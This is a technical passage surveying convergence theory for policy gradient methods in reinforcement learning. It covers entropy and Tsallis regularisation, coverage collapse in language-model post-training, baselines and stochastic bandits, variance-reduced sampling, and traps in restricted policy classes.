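$$V^{\pi_\tau^\star}(\rho)+\frac{\tau\log|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ V_\tau^{\pi_\tau^\star}(\rho)\ \ge\ V_\tau^{\pi^\star}(\rho)\ \ge\ V^\star(\rho).$$

The first inequality holds because discounted entropy is at most $\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, the second because $\pi_\tau^\star$ maximises $V_\tau$, and the third because entropy is never negative. The bias is therefore at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, four actions, rewards up to 1 and values up to 100, this bound guarantees a bias of at most 0.1 only if $\tau\le7.2\times10^{-4}$.

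The optimisation error needs part of the budget as well. To come within $\varepsilon$ of $V^\star$, Cen and colleagues set $\tau=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(4\log|\mathcal A|)$, which is $1.8\times10^{-4}$ here. Soft policy iteration then takes about 870 updates, compared with a bound of 200,000 for the unregularised natural gradient. But it multiplies the Q values by $1/\tau\approx5{,}500$ before exponentiating, so the result is almost policy iteration. With a fixed shorter step, the bound for the regularised method is of order

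$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta\,\varepsilon}\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

which has no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ than the unregularised bound. Much of the apparent gain on the original problem comes from the long step, as it did for mirror descent with growing steps.

For any particular process, the bias is far smaller than the linear bound once $\tau$ is small. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the bias falls exponentially in $1/\tau$, with an exponent that depends on the problem, and give a lower bound that matches up to a polynomial factor. In the running example at $\tau=0.1$, the bias is $4.5\times10^{-5}$, while the linear bound is 0.069.

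If the problem is unknown, the bound on the bias still has to be linear in $\tau$. For two actions whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the bias is $\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta/\tau})$, which reaches $0.28\tau$ when $\Delta$ is about $1.3\tau$. With continuous actions, the exponential improvement can disappear because actions near the best one are almost as good. For example, if the reward is $1-|a-\tfrac12|$ for $a$ between 0 and 1, the regularised optimum loses about $\tau$ in reward for all small $\tau$.

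### Shrinking the strength over time

Annealing, which starts with a large $\tau$ and reduces it, is a natural way to remove the bias. With natural gradients, after $k$ updates at a fixed $\tau$, the bias is roughly $e^{-\Delta'/\tau}$ for some problem-dependent $\Delta'$, and the optimisation error is roughly $e^{-\eta\tau k}$. The two are equal at $\tau=\sqrt{\Delta'/(\eta k)}$, where both are $e^{-\sqrt{\Delta'\eta k}}$. Müller and Cayci obtain this rate, in which the error falls exponentially in $\sqrt{k}$. It improves on earlier guarantees for the regularised method, but the unregularised natural gradient with a constant step eventually does better, with an error exponential in $k$.

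For plain softmax gradients, Mei and colleagues have only partial results, all for problems with a single state. Their two-stage method runs entropy-regularised ascent and then switches the regulariser off. The regularised optimum ranks the actions by reward, so the best action is the most probable when stage two begins, and the $5K^2/t$ bound for a uniform start applies from then on. But stage one takes on the order of $e^{1/\tau}$ updates, a factor of about 22,000 at $\tau=0.1$. With exact gradients, a uniform start has the same bound without stage one.

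They also let the strength fall as $\tau_t=\alpha\Delta/\log t$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two highest rewards and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The gap is then at most

$$\frac{K}{t^{1/\alpha}}+\frac{C\log t}{\exp\big(\sum_{s<t}\min_a\pi_{\theta_s}(a)\big)}$$

for a constant $C$. The first term is the bias, and for $\alpha<1$ it beats the $1/t$ rate of unregularised ascent. The second is the optimisation error, and it shrinks only if the sum keeps growing. If the policy keeps up with the moving optimum, its smallest probability is at most $t^{-1/\alpha}$, so for $\alpha<1$ the sum stays finite and the bound proves nothing. Mei and colleagues saw the faster rate in simulations and conjecture that it holds in some cases. The schedule also requires knowing $\Delta$.

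### Matching the policy class to the regulariser

The barrier pushes hard but biases heavily, while entropy biases little but pushes too weakly. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* looks for something in between by changing the parametrisation and the regulariser together. Given logits $\theta$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it defines the $f$-softargmax policy

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{\nu}\Big\{\sum_a\nu(a)\,\theta_{s,a}-\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,f\Big(\frac{\nu(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big)\Big\},$$

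where $f$ is a strictly convex function. The subtracted sum is an $f$-divergence, a generalisation of the KL divergence, and the same divergence multiplied by $\tau$ serves as the regulariser. The best logits are then the regularised Q values divided by $\tau$, as they are for softmax with entropy, which is the special case $f(u)=u\log u-u+1$.

The alternative that the paper recommends is the Tsallis family, with a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1/2$ the policy is

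$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\Big(1+\tfrac12(m_s-\theta_{s,a})\Big)^{-2},$$

where $m_s$ makes the probabilities sum to one. An action whose logit is 100 below $m_s$ keeps 1/2,601 of its reference probability. Under softmax the corresponding factor would be about $10^{-44}$.

The proof depends on how low a probability can fall before raising it is certain to improve the regularised objective. As $u \to 0$, the derivative of $f$ tends to $-\infty$ like $\log u$ for entropy, and much faster, like $-1/\sqrt u$, for Tsallis with $\alpha=1/2$. With ten states, two actions, a uniform starting distribution, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, the theorem's threshold, as a fraction of the reference probability, is about $e^{-165{,}000}$ for entropy and $1.4\times10^{-10}$ for Tsallis. After every update, the algorithm raises any probability that is well below the threshold, which never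 lowers the regularised value. Gradient domination then holds with one constant for the whole run.

By making $\tau$ proportional to the target accuracy, the paper turns this into a guarantee on the original objective for the last policy, with gradients estimated from samples. For softmax with entropy the bound on the number of samples contains

$$\exp\Big(\frac{|\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}|}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3\mu_{\min}}\Big),$$

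where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ now stands for a lower bound on the reference probabilities and $\mu_{\min}$ for the smallest starting probability. For Tsallis it is polynomial, and with the best choice of $\alpha$ it grows like $\varepsilon^{-12}$ up to logarithmic factors. The improvement is one of kind rather than of practical size. With $\alpha$ near zero, the bound contains about the 36th power of the effective horizon, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

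The experiments test the idea in a different algorithm, PPO with the Tsallis policy and regulariser in place of softmax and entropy. On a pole-balancing task, values of $\alpha$ below 1 beat standard PPO, and the margin grew as the reward became noisier. On DeepSea, a grid where only one sequence of moves earns the reward, $\alpha=0.7$ did best, and its lead grew with the size of the grid. No single $\alpha$ was best in every setting.

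### Coverage collapse in language-model training

Developers of language models use policy gradients in post-training, the stage in which rewards improve an already capable base model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat a prompt as a state and a complete response as a single action, so the process has no dynamics. Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty that ties the policy to the base model,

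$$V(\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

which is entropy regularisation, up to a constant, if the base model is uniform.

A good base model may make learning easy. Huang and colleagues measure its quality by response coverage, $C_\pi$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that the model gives an optimal response. Lower coverage is better. A coverage of 6 on a single prompt means that the model gives an optimal response one time in six, so sampling a handful of responses and keeping the best would usually produce an optimal one.

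Their Theorem 2.1 shows that gradient ascent can nevertheless be extremely slow. For every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/64$ there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a base model with coverage of at most 6. The policy has one softmax logit per response and starts from the base model, and the gradients are exact. The result holds for any step size $\eta$ up to $1/5$ and any penalty strength, including zero. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward from update $T$ onwards, then at some earlier update $t$ its coverage was

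$$C_{\pi_t}=e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)},\qquad\text{and}\qquad T=\Omega\Big(\frac{C_{\pi_t}}{\eta\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The symbols $\Theta$ and $\Omega$ hide constants, so the theorem does not give a number of updates for any particular $\varepsilon$. In what Huang and colleagues call coverage collapse, the probability of the optimal response falls almost to zero while the expected reward rises, and the reward then plateaus until that probability recovers.

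Even from a good start, policy gradient can favour a worse response. Suppose the optimal response has reward 1 and probability 1/6, another has reward 0.99 and probability 1/2, and the rest earn nothing. The gradient is 0.056 for the optimal response's logit and 0.164 for the second response's, so the second response's logit rises faster even though its reward is lower. A uniform start would prevent this. The problem arises here in a single state, whereas the exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues required a long chain of states.

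### Why a fixed reference fails and resetting it helps

The policy that maximises the penalised objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, and its reward is at most $\tau\log C_{\mathrm{base}}$ below the best. To guarantee a loss of at most $1/64$ when $C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$, $\tau$ must therefore be about 0.009 or less. The penalty adds $\tau\log k$ to the effective reward of a response that has become $k$ times rarer than in the base model. With $\tau$ at 0.009, it offsets a disadvantage of 0.1 only once the response is about 100,000 times rarer, and by then the gradient for the response's logit is tiny.

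A strong penalty prevents the collapse but also limits how much the policy can improve. If one of six responses earns 1 and the others earn 0, the policy that maximises the regularised objective at $\tau=1$ gives the optimal response a probability of only 0.35.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to keep the penalty strong and repeatedly reset the reference to the latest policy. Each round then approximates one step of mirror descent, with the target $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. If every round is exact, the policy after $t$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{tr/\tau}$, and its gap is at most

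$$\frac{\tau\log C_{\mathrm{base}}}{t}.$$

After $t$ rounds of resetting, the policy is exactly the one that a single penalty of strength $\tau/t$ would select. Resetting is therefore a form of annealing in which every subproblem stays easy to solve, and the probability of an optimal response rises at every round. In the example with one optimal response in six, six rounds at $\tau=1$ raise its probability to 0.988.

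Real rounds are not exact. Huang and colleagues prove that $T$ rounds still give a gap of at most $\tau\log(2C_{\mathrm{base}})/T$ if the KL divergence from each new policy to its target is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,C_{\mathrm{base}}\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

For most prompts, the probability of an optimal response then never falls below half its value in the base model. With $C_{\mathrm{base}}=6$, $\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=1/64$, the theorem requires 160 rounds, each with a strict tolerance of about $1.7\times10^{-8}$, and its guarantee covers at least 80% of prompts.

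To show that gradient ascent can meet it, they analyse a simplified PPO without clipping, in which the policies are softmax functions of fixed features and the reward is linear in the same features. A strong penalty keeps each policy within a constant factor of its reference and its target, and a local version of concavity holds in that neighbourhood. The total number of gradient steps is of order $C_{\mathrm{base}}B^3/\varepsilon^3$ up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the features times the size of the reward's coefficients. On the problems of Theorem 2.1 this is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with a number exponential in $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for a fixed reference. In a run with exact gradients on a modified version of those problems, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the plateau.

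The same framework covers the method that trained the Kimi language models, which uses least squares to fit $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ to the reward minus its average. For softmax policies with fixed features, this objective is convex in the parameters, so no round has to deal with non-concavity. But subtracting the average reward shifts the target slightly, and controlling that error requires a penalty that grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. This requires more rounds, and the bound on gradient steps rises from order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ to $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$.

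## Learning from sampled gradients

Most of the convergence results so far assume exact gradients. In practice an agent runs its current policy, observes rewards only for the actions it chooses, and estimates the gradient from them. Even if the estimate is correct on average, the agent can settle on a suboptimal policy, because the policy also determines which data the agent collects. If unlucky samples make the best action very improbable, the agent may never choose it again and so never learn that it is the best. Natural policy gradient, which converges exponentially fast with exact gradients, is especially vulnerable to this.

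### Committing to the wrong action

Take again the one-state problem with rewards 1 and 0, where the better action has logit $z$ and probability $p$ and the other logit stays at zero. At each update the agent chooses one action. To estimate the natural gradient, it subtracts a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the reward and divides the result by the probability of the chosen action. The update therefore adds

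- $\eta(1-b)/p$ to $z$ if the agent chose the better action,
- $\eta\,b/(1-p)$ if it chose the worse one.

The average change in $z$ is $\eta$ for every baseline $b$, but the baseline does affect the update after a particular choice. Setting $b=-1$ amounts to adding 1 to both rewards. Choosing the worse action then lowers $z$ by at least $\eta$, which makes the agent more likely to choose it again.

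With $\eta=1$ and a start at $p=1/2$, one, two and three wrong choices in a row reduce $p$ to 0.12, 0.042 and 0.015. The probability that the agent never chooses the better action is the product of the probabilities of each wrong choice, $0.5\times0.88\times0.958\times0.985\times\cdots\approx0.41$. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved that this probability is positive for every negative baseline, constant step size and starting point. When they simulated $b=-1$ at three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action.

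Plain policy gradient does not divide by the probability of the chosen action. In the same problem, a wrong choice lowers $z$ by only $\eta p$, so $1/p$ grows by about $\eta$ per update and the better action's probability $p$ falls like $1/(\eta t)$. These probabilities sum to infinity over time, so with probability 1 the agent eventually chooses the better action.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* turns this comparison into a general criterion, the committal rate. This is the exponent $\alpha$ for which $1-\pi_t(a)$ shrinks like $t^{-\alpha}$ when the agent samples the same action $a$ at every step. The probability of choosing $a$ forever is the product of the $\pi_t(a)$, which is positive exactly when the sum of $1-\pi_t(a)$ is finite, and so when $\alpha>1$. Plain softmax ascent has $\alpha=1$. Under the natural gradient with positive rewards, $1-\pi_t(a)$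 shrinks exponentially. The same happens under normalised ascent, because each step has a fixed length and the sampled action's logit rises at a constant rate.

| Method (one state) | Exact gradient | One sampled action per update |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax ascent | Gap shrinks like $1/t$ | Converges to the best policy in probability |
| Natural gradient | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action, with positive probability |
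| Normalised ascent | Gap shrinks exponentially | Can settle on any action, with positive probability |

The paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for any algorithm that learns only from its own samples and has no outside information about which actions are optimal. Such an algorithm can converge to the best policy with probability 1, but no faster than $1/t$. The proof assumes noiseless rewards, which the paper calls a significant limitation.

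Running a fast method several times and keeping the best result makes failure unlikely. In the example above, a run fails with probability 0.42, including cases where the agent tries the better action and later abandons it. Ten independent runs all fail with probability about 0.0002, but the agent needs ten times as much data and has to evaluate ten final policies.

### Why the baseline matters

Researchers usually subtract a baseline to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. To test whether variance explains the baseline's effect, Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give equal variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at some $b^*$, so $b^*+\epsilon$ and $b^*-\epsilon$ give the same variance. In the two-action problem $b^*=1-p$, where both updates equal $\eta$ and the variance is zero. They proved that the natural gradient with baseline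 $b^*+\epsilon$ converges to the best policy in probability if $\epsilon$ is between $-1$ and $1$, but can settle on the worse action if $\epsilon<-1$. For $\epsilon\ge1$ they proved only that $z$ eventually exceeds any given threshold.

A high baseline helps because it encourages exploration. When the reward is below the baseline, the update makes the chosen action less likely, so the agent is more likely to try others. A low baseline makes whatever action the agent chooses more likely.

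Minimising variance can be harmful. For the natural gradient, the minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards weighted by $1/\pi(a)$. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, the policy almost always chooses the second action, and the other two are equally rare. The baseline is then about 0.5. The second action's reward is above this baseline, so the action becomes more probable each time the policy chooses it. Chung and colleagues proved that on this problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to a suboptimal policy with positive probability, while a baseline with larger variance leads to the best policy with probability 1.

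Practitioners usually subtract the policy's current value, $V$, from the sampled reward. When the policy almost always chooses one action, $V$ is close to that action's reward, so choosing it again barely changes the policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline the sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy with probability 1, at a rate of $1/t$. The variance of the gradient estimate still grows without bound as any action's probability goes to zero, so bounded variance is not necessary for convergence.

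The theorem needs an unusual step size when rewards are noisy:

$$\eta_t=\frac{\pi_t(a_t)\,|r(a_t)-V_t|}{8R_{\max}^2},$$

where $a_t$ is the chosen action, $r(a_t)$ its mean reward and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward in absolute value. The factor $\pi_t(a_t)$ cancels the division by the same probability in the natural gradient, which removes much of what distinguished it from plain ascent. The formula also contains the true mean reward and the true value of the policy, neither of which a learning agent knows. With noiseless rewards, a constant step size never lowers the value.

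Chung and colleagues propose separating data collection from the policy being trained. If the agent samples every action with a large enough probability at each update, regardless of how likely the action is under the trained policy, the natural gradient converges in probability to the best policy.

### The stochastic gradient bandit

A one-state problem with unknown, noisy rewards is called a bandit. Plain policy gradient on a bandit chooses an action $a_t$, observes a reward $R_t$ and updates every logit by

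$$\theta_a\leftarrow\theta_a+\eta\,\big(\mathbf 1\{a=a_t\}-\pi_\theta(a)\big)\,R_t .$$

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the probability of the best action almost surely tends to 1 for every constant step size $\eta$. Earlier proofs relied on smoothness and on controlling the noise, so they required small or shrinking steps. The new proof is instead based on how often the agent samples each action.

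First, if the agent chooses an action $a$ only finitely often, the logit of $a$ stays bounded. The logit changes by at most a constant each time the agent chooses $a$, and by at most a constant times $\pi_t(a)$ at every other step. By a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the agent chooses $a$ finitely often exactly when the sum of the $\pi_t(a)$ is finite, so in this case the total change in the logit is finite.

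It follows that the agent chooses at least two actions infinitely often. Suppose it chose only action $i$ infinitely often. The other logits would stay bounded, and so would the logit of $i$, because each choice of $i$ changes it by at most a constant times $1-\pi_t(i)$, and these numbers have a finite sum. Every action's probability would then stay above some positive number, so the agent would choose every action infinitely often, contradicting the assumption.

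With two actions whose mean rewards differ by $\Delta$, the better action's logit rises on average by $\eta\Delta\,\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$ per update, where $\pi_t$ is its probability. The variance of the noise in each update is at most a constant times $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$. Let $S$ be the sum of $\pi_t(1-\pi_t)$ over all updates so far, which grows without limit because the agent keeps choosing both actions. The total expected rise is proportional to $S$, while the accumulated noise is only of order $\sqrt S$, up to logarithmic factors, so the rise eventually exceeds the noise. The theorem for more than two actions assumes that no two of them have the same mean reward.

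The guarantee is asymptotic, and performance over any practical period can still be very poor. In the two-action problem with $b=-1$, let $\eta=10$ and start again from $p=1/2$. After one wrong choice $p$ is 0.0067, and $1/p$ then grows by about 10 with each further wrong choice. About 16% of runs have still not tried the better action after a million updates. In general, the probability of not having tried it after $n$ updates falls like $n^{-1/\eta}$. The expected regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, is therefore at least of order $n^{1-1/\eta}$ for $\eta>1$. Good bandit algorithms have regret that grows only like $\log n$.

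### How small the step must be for fast learning

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies the same algorithm in continuous time with Gaussian noise. For two actions, a step size slightly below $\Delta$ gives regret of about $\log n/(2\Delta)$, the best possible for an algorithm whose step size can depend on $\Delta$.

More actions make the problem much harder. Suppose that there are $k$ actions, the second-best is worse than the best by a small $\Delta$, and all the others are worse by 1. Lattimore proves that if $k$ is at least $C\log(n/\Delta)$ and the step size is between $C\Delta^2$ and $c/k$, for constants $C$ and $c$, the expected regret over $n$ rounds is of order $n\Delta$. The agent does little better than if it picked one of the two good actions at random and never switched.

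This happens because the logits of the two good actions rise while the many bad actions lose probability, and the larger logit rises faster. The agent cannot yet tell the two rewards apart, so noise determines which action leads. By the time the bad actions are negligible, one good action has nearly all the probability, and it may be the worse of the two. With exact gradients, this cannot happen from a uniform start.

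A small enough step prevents the race. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves for the ordinary discrete algorithm that if

$$\eta\le\frac{\Delta_{\min}^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(nk)},$$

the regret is at most of order $k\log k\,\log n/\eta$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest positive differences from the best reward. With ten actions, $\Delta_{\min}=0.1$ and $\Delta_{\max}=1$, the step size must be about $4\times10^{-6}$ for a run of $10^8$ updates. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the bound would then be about $10^8$, no better than choosing the worst action every time.

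*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) obtains logarithmic regret in the same continuous-time model with a step-size threshold of order $1/k$, far above $\Delta_{\min}^2$ when the two best actions are close. This need not conflict with Lattimore's lower bound, which requires the number of actions to grow with $\log n$. For a fixed number of actions, the lower bound therefore covers only runs up to a certain length, whereas a logarithmic rate describes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity. An agent could have large regret for an exponentially long time and still have logarithmic regret in the end.

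### Estimating gradients from trajectories

With many states, an agent estimates the gradient from whole trajectories. To avoid cutting off the infinite discounted sum, it can stop each episode after every step with probability $1-\gamma$ and add up the rewards without discounting. An unbiased estimate from one trajectory is

$$g=\sum_{h}r_h\sum_{l\le h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_l\mid s_l),$$

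where $r_h$ is the reward for the action at step $h$. It credits each reward to all the actions taken up to that point. If the rewards are at most 1 in size and $\nabla\log\pi$ is never longer than $C_1$, the variance is at most $4C_1^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. For a tabular softmax policy at $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 8 million.

Gradient ascent on a smooth objective needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates to find a point where the expected gradient norm is at most $\varepsilon$. Each update needs a gradient estimate with error of order $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories, so the total is on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ trajectories.

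Variance-reduced methods lower this to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ by reusing earlier estimates. The agent occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch. In between, it estimates only how much the gradient has changed since the last update, using the same trajectories for both policies. Consecutive policies are close, so the change is small and a few trajectories are enough to estimate it. Errors in these estimates accumulate, so the step size must be of order $\varepsilon$. That raises the number of updates to $\varepsilon^{-3}$, but each needs only a constant number of trajectories on average.

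A trajectory from one policy is not a fair sample from another, so the agent weights it by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. These weights can have infinite variance, for example in a one-step problem with a Gaussian policy whose standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times that of the policy that collected the data. Most earlier proofs assumed a bound on the variance. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, remove this assumption by drawing each trajectory from one of the two policies at random. The denominator of the weight is then the average of the two probabilities, so no weight exceeds 2. They prove the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rate for policies whose $\nabla\log\pi$ is bounded and does not change too abruptly with the parameters.

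Paczolay and colleagues also prove that $\varepsilon^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ are the best possible rates for the two kinds of method, but in a model where the learner receives only rewards and the vectors $\nabla\log\pi$, not states or actions, and where rewards may depend directly on the policy's parameters. Nobody has yet proved these lower bounds for an ordinary Markov decision process.

### From a small gradient to a small gap

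A small gradient is of little use by itself, as the plateaus of softmax showed. Proofs of near-optimality for general policies usually assume weak gradient domination: for some constants $\chi>0$ and $\psi\ge0$ and every $\theta$,

$$V^\star-V(\theta)\le\chi\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|+\psi .$$

Here $V^\star$ is the best value in the policy class. Every stationary point is then within $\psi$ of it.

One way to justify the inequality is Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires every eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix $F(\theta)$ to be at least some $\mu_F>0$ for every $\theta$. Every direction in parameter space must then change the policy's behaviour by at least a minimum amount. Let $w=F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla V(\theta)$ be the natural gradient. As in the least-squares problem for natural policy gradient, $(1-\gamma)\,w^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the best linear approximation to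 the advantage. Substituting it into the performance difference lemma bounds the gap by the length of $w$ times $C_1$, plus a term for the approximation error. Since $w$ is at most $1/\mu_F$ times as long as the gradient, this gives

$$\chi=\frac{C_1}{\mu_F},\qquad \psi=\frac{\kappa\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}$ is the mean squared approximation error under the current policy. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest ratio, over all policies in the class, between how often the optimal policy and the current one visit a state-action pair.

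Under weak gradient domination, plain sampled ascent needs only $\varepsilon^{-3}$ trajectories to come within $\psi+\varepsilon$ of the best value, up to logarithmic factors. While the gap is well above $\varepsilon$ the gradient cannot be too small, so on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$ updates are enough, each with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ trajectories. The first analysis under Fisher non-degeneracy, in 2020, had given $\varepsilon^{-4}$ for plain ascent and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for natural and variance-reduced methods. Later work improved these rates:

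| Method | Trajectories, up to logarithmic factors | Extra information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampled gradients | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | None |
| Normalised steps with momentum | $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ | None |
| Variance reduction with curvature | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Products of the Hessian with a vector |
| Accelerated natural gradient | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | Fisher information |
| Variance reduction with mixed sampling | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | The previous policy's parameters |

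The last row is the October 2026 result of Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*. Their method uses the same two-policy sampling as Paczolay and colleagues, and the guarantee covers the last policy. With steps of order $\varepsilon$, it makes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates at a constant average cost. For rewards of at most 1 in size, the bound is

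$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\chi^3}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Cesani and colleagues also prove that some problems satisfying weak gradient domination require on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories from any algorithm. The reason is statistical: even without bad stationary points, random outcomes hide small differences in value. The two bounds match in $\varepsilon$, but not in the horizon, and the upper bound also contains $\chi^3$.

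### When the assumptions hide the difficulty

For softmax policies, much of the difficulty lies in $\chi$. Tabular softmax violates Fisher non-degeneracy because its Fisher matrix is singular. Fixing one logit per state removes this singularity, but with one state and two actions the matrix is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one action, and this tends to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

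Weak gradient domination fails only as $p$ approaches 0. With rewards 1 and 0, the gap is $1/p$ times the derivative, so when $\psi=0$, $\chi$ must be at least $1/p$, and no finite $\chi$ works for all logits. At $p=10^{-4}$, the factor $\chi^3$ in the upper bound is at least $10^{12}$. If $z$ is limited to a symmetric range wide enough for $p$ to reach $1-\varepsilon$, $p$ can also fall to $\varepsilon$, where $\chi$ must be about $1/\varepsilon$. The upper bound then grows like $\varepsilon^{-5}$ rather than $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The assumption treats as a constant the same small probability that made exact softmax ascent slow. The sample bound for Tsallis policies, whose domination constant is proved rather than assumed, grows like $\varepsilon^{-12}$.

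Gaussian policies for continuous actions fit the assumption more naturally. If the mean is a linear function of state features and the variance is fixed, $F$ is the average outer product of the features divided by the variance. Its smallest eigenvalue stays away from zero only if every policy in the class visits states whose features span the feature space. On a long chain where a poor policy rarely leaves the start, $\mu_F$ can be tiny, so the difficulty of exploration is now hidden in the assumption.

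The theorems with defensive sampling also require a bound $C_1$ on $\nabla\log\pi$, which is unbounded for Gaussian policies. Softmax policies fail the eigenvalue condition, so the two most common policy families each fail one of the two main conditions. Some policies satisfy both. For instance, adding Cauchy noise to the mean gives a bounded $\nabla\log\pi$ and constant Fisher information per feature direction, although the policy must still visit varied states.

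The error term $\psi$ can also make a guarantee vacuous. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa=100$ and a mean squared error of only $10^{-4}$ in the advantages, $\psi$ is 100, which is the largest value a policy can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cesani and colleagues measure the error under the current policy, which an agent can estimate from its own data, but this introduces the factor $\kappa$. Earlier work measured it under the optimal policy, which the agent does not know.

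Their experiments show a risk in relying on the assumption. On a simulated swimming robot, the variance-reduced method reached high returns with fewer trajectories than plain ascent, but normalised ascent with momentum quickly converged to a local optimum. If weak gradient domination holds on that task, $\psi$ must be at least as large as the gap between that local optimum and the best policy.

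## Restricted policy classes and continuous problems

Most of the guarantees so far are for tabular policies, which can change in one state without changing in any other. A problem with continuous states has infinitely many states, so its policies must share parameters across them. This sharing excludes some policies from the class, and gradient ascent can then stop at a poor local maximum even if the class contains the best policy.

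### A trap in a class that contains the best policy

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. At each step the agent chooses which state to occupy next. The reward is 1 for staying on the right, 1/2 for staying on the left, and 0 for crossing. (The paper uses costs of 0, 1 and 2 instead.) If $\gamma>1/2$, the best policy always chooses right. The policy class contains the policies that choose right with the same probability $\theta$ in both states, so it includes the best policy, at $\theta=1$.

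From the second step on, the agent is on the right with probability $\theta$, wherever it started. If episodes start equally often in the two states, the value is

$$V=\frac14+\frac\theta4+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big(\theta^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2\Big).$$

At $\gamma=0.9$ the value is 4.75 at $\theta=0$ and 9.5 at $\theta=1$, with a minimum at $\theta\approx0.32$. Gradient ascent started below this minimum ends at $\theta=0$, a local maximum with half the best value. The mismatch coefficient is only 1.9, so poor coverage does not explain the failure. The curve resembles the earlier one for an agent that could not tell its states apart, because forcing two states to share one parameter has the same effect.

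Such classes arise in practice when an agent mixes ready-made controllers. Zaki, Mohan and colleagues (2022), in *Actor-Critic based Improper Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that draws one of several fixed controllers at every step, with softmax probabilities that do not depend on the state. A mixture can outperform every controller in it. In one example, a server handles two queues, each receiving 0.49 jobs per step on average. One controller almost always serves the first queue and the other almost always serves the second, so either alone lets a queue grow without limit, while an even mixture keeps both stable.

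Zaki and colleagues state that exact softmax ascent converges to the best mixture at rate $1/t$ in finite processes, using a non-uniform Łojasiewicz inequality. The two-state example shows that this cannot hold for every set of controllers, because "always left" and "always right" are fixed controllers. At $\theta\approx0.32$ the gradient is zero, although both controllers have substantial probability and the value is about 6 below the best. Starting from equal weights can also fail, since three copies of "always left" and one of "always right" give $\theta=1/4$, from which gradient ascent with small steps converges to "always left". The result therefore needs conditions on the controllers that exclude such cases.

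### Closure under policy improvement

Bhandari and Russo identify when a restricted class has no bad stationary points. Their argument uses a simpler one-step problem, which is to choose a policy $\pi'$ for the current step on the assumption that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$B_\pi(\pi')=\sum_s d^\pi_\mu(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Apart from differentiability and a starting distribution that covers the states an optimal policy visits, they require two conditions:

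- **Closure:** for every policy $\pi$ in the class, the class also contains a policy that is greedy with respect to $Q^\pi$ in every state.
- **A well-behaved one-step problem:** for every $\pi$ in the class, $B_\pi$ has no suboptimal stationary points as a function of the parameters of $\pi'$.

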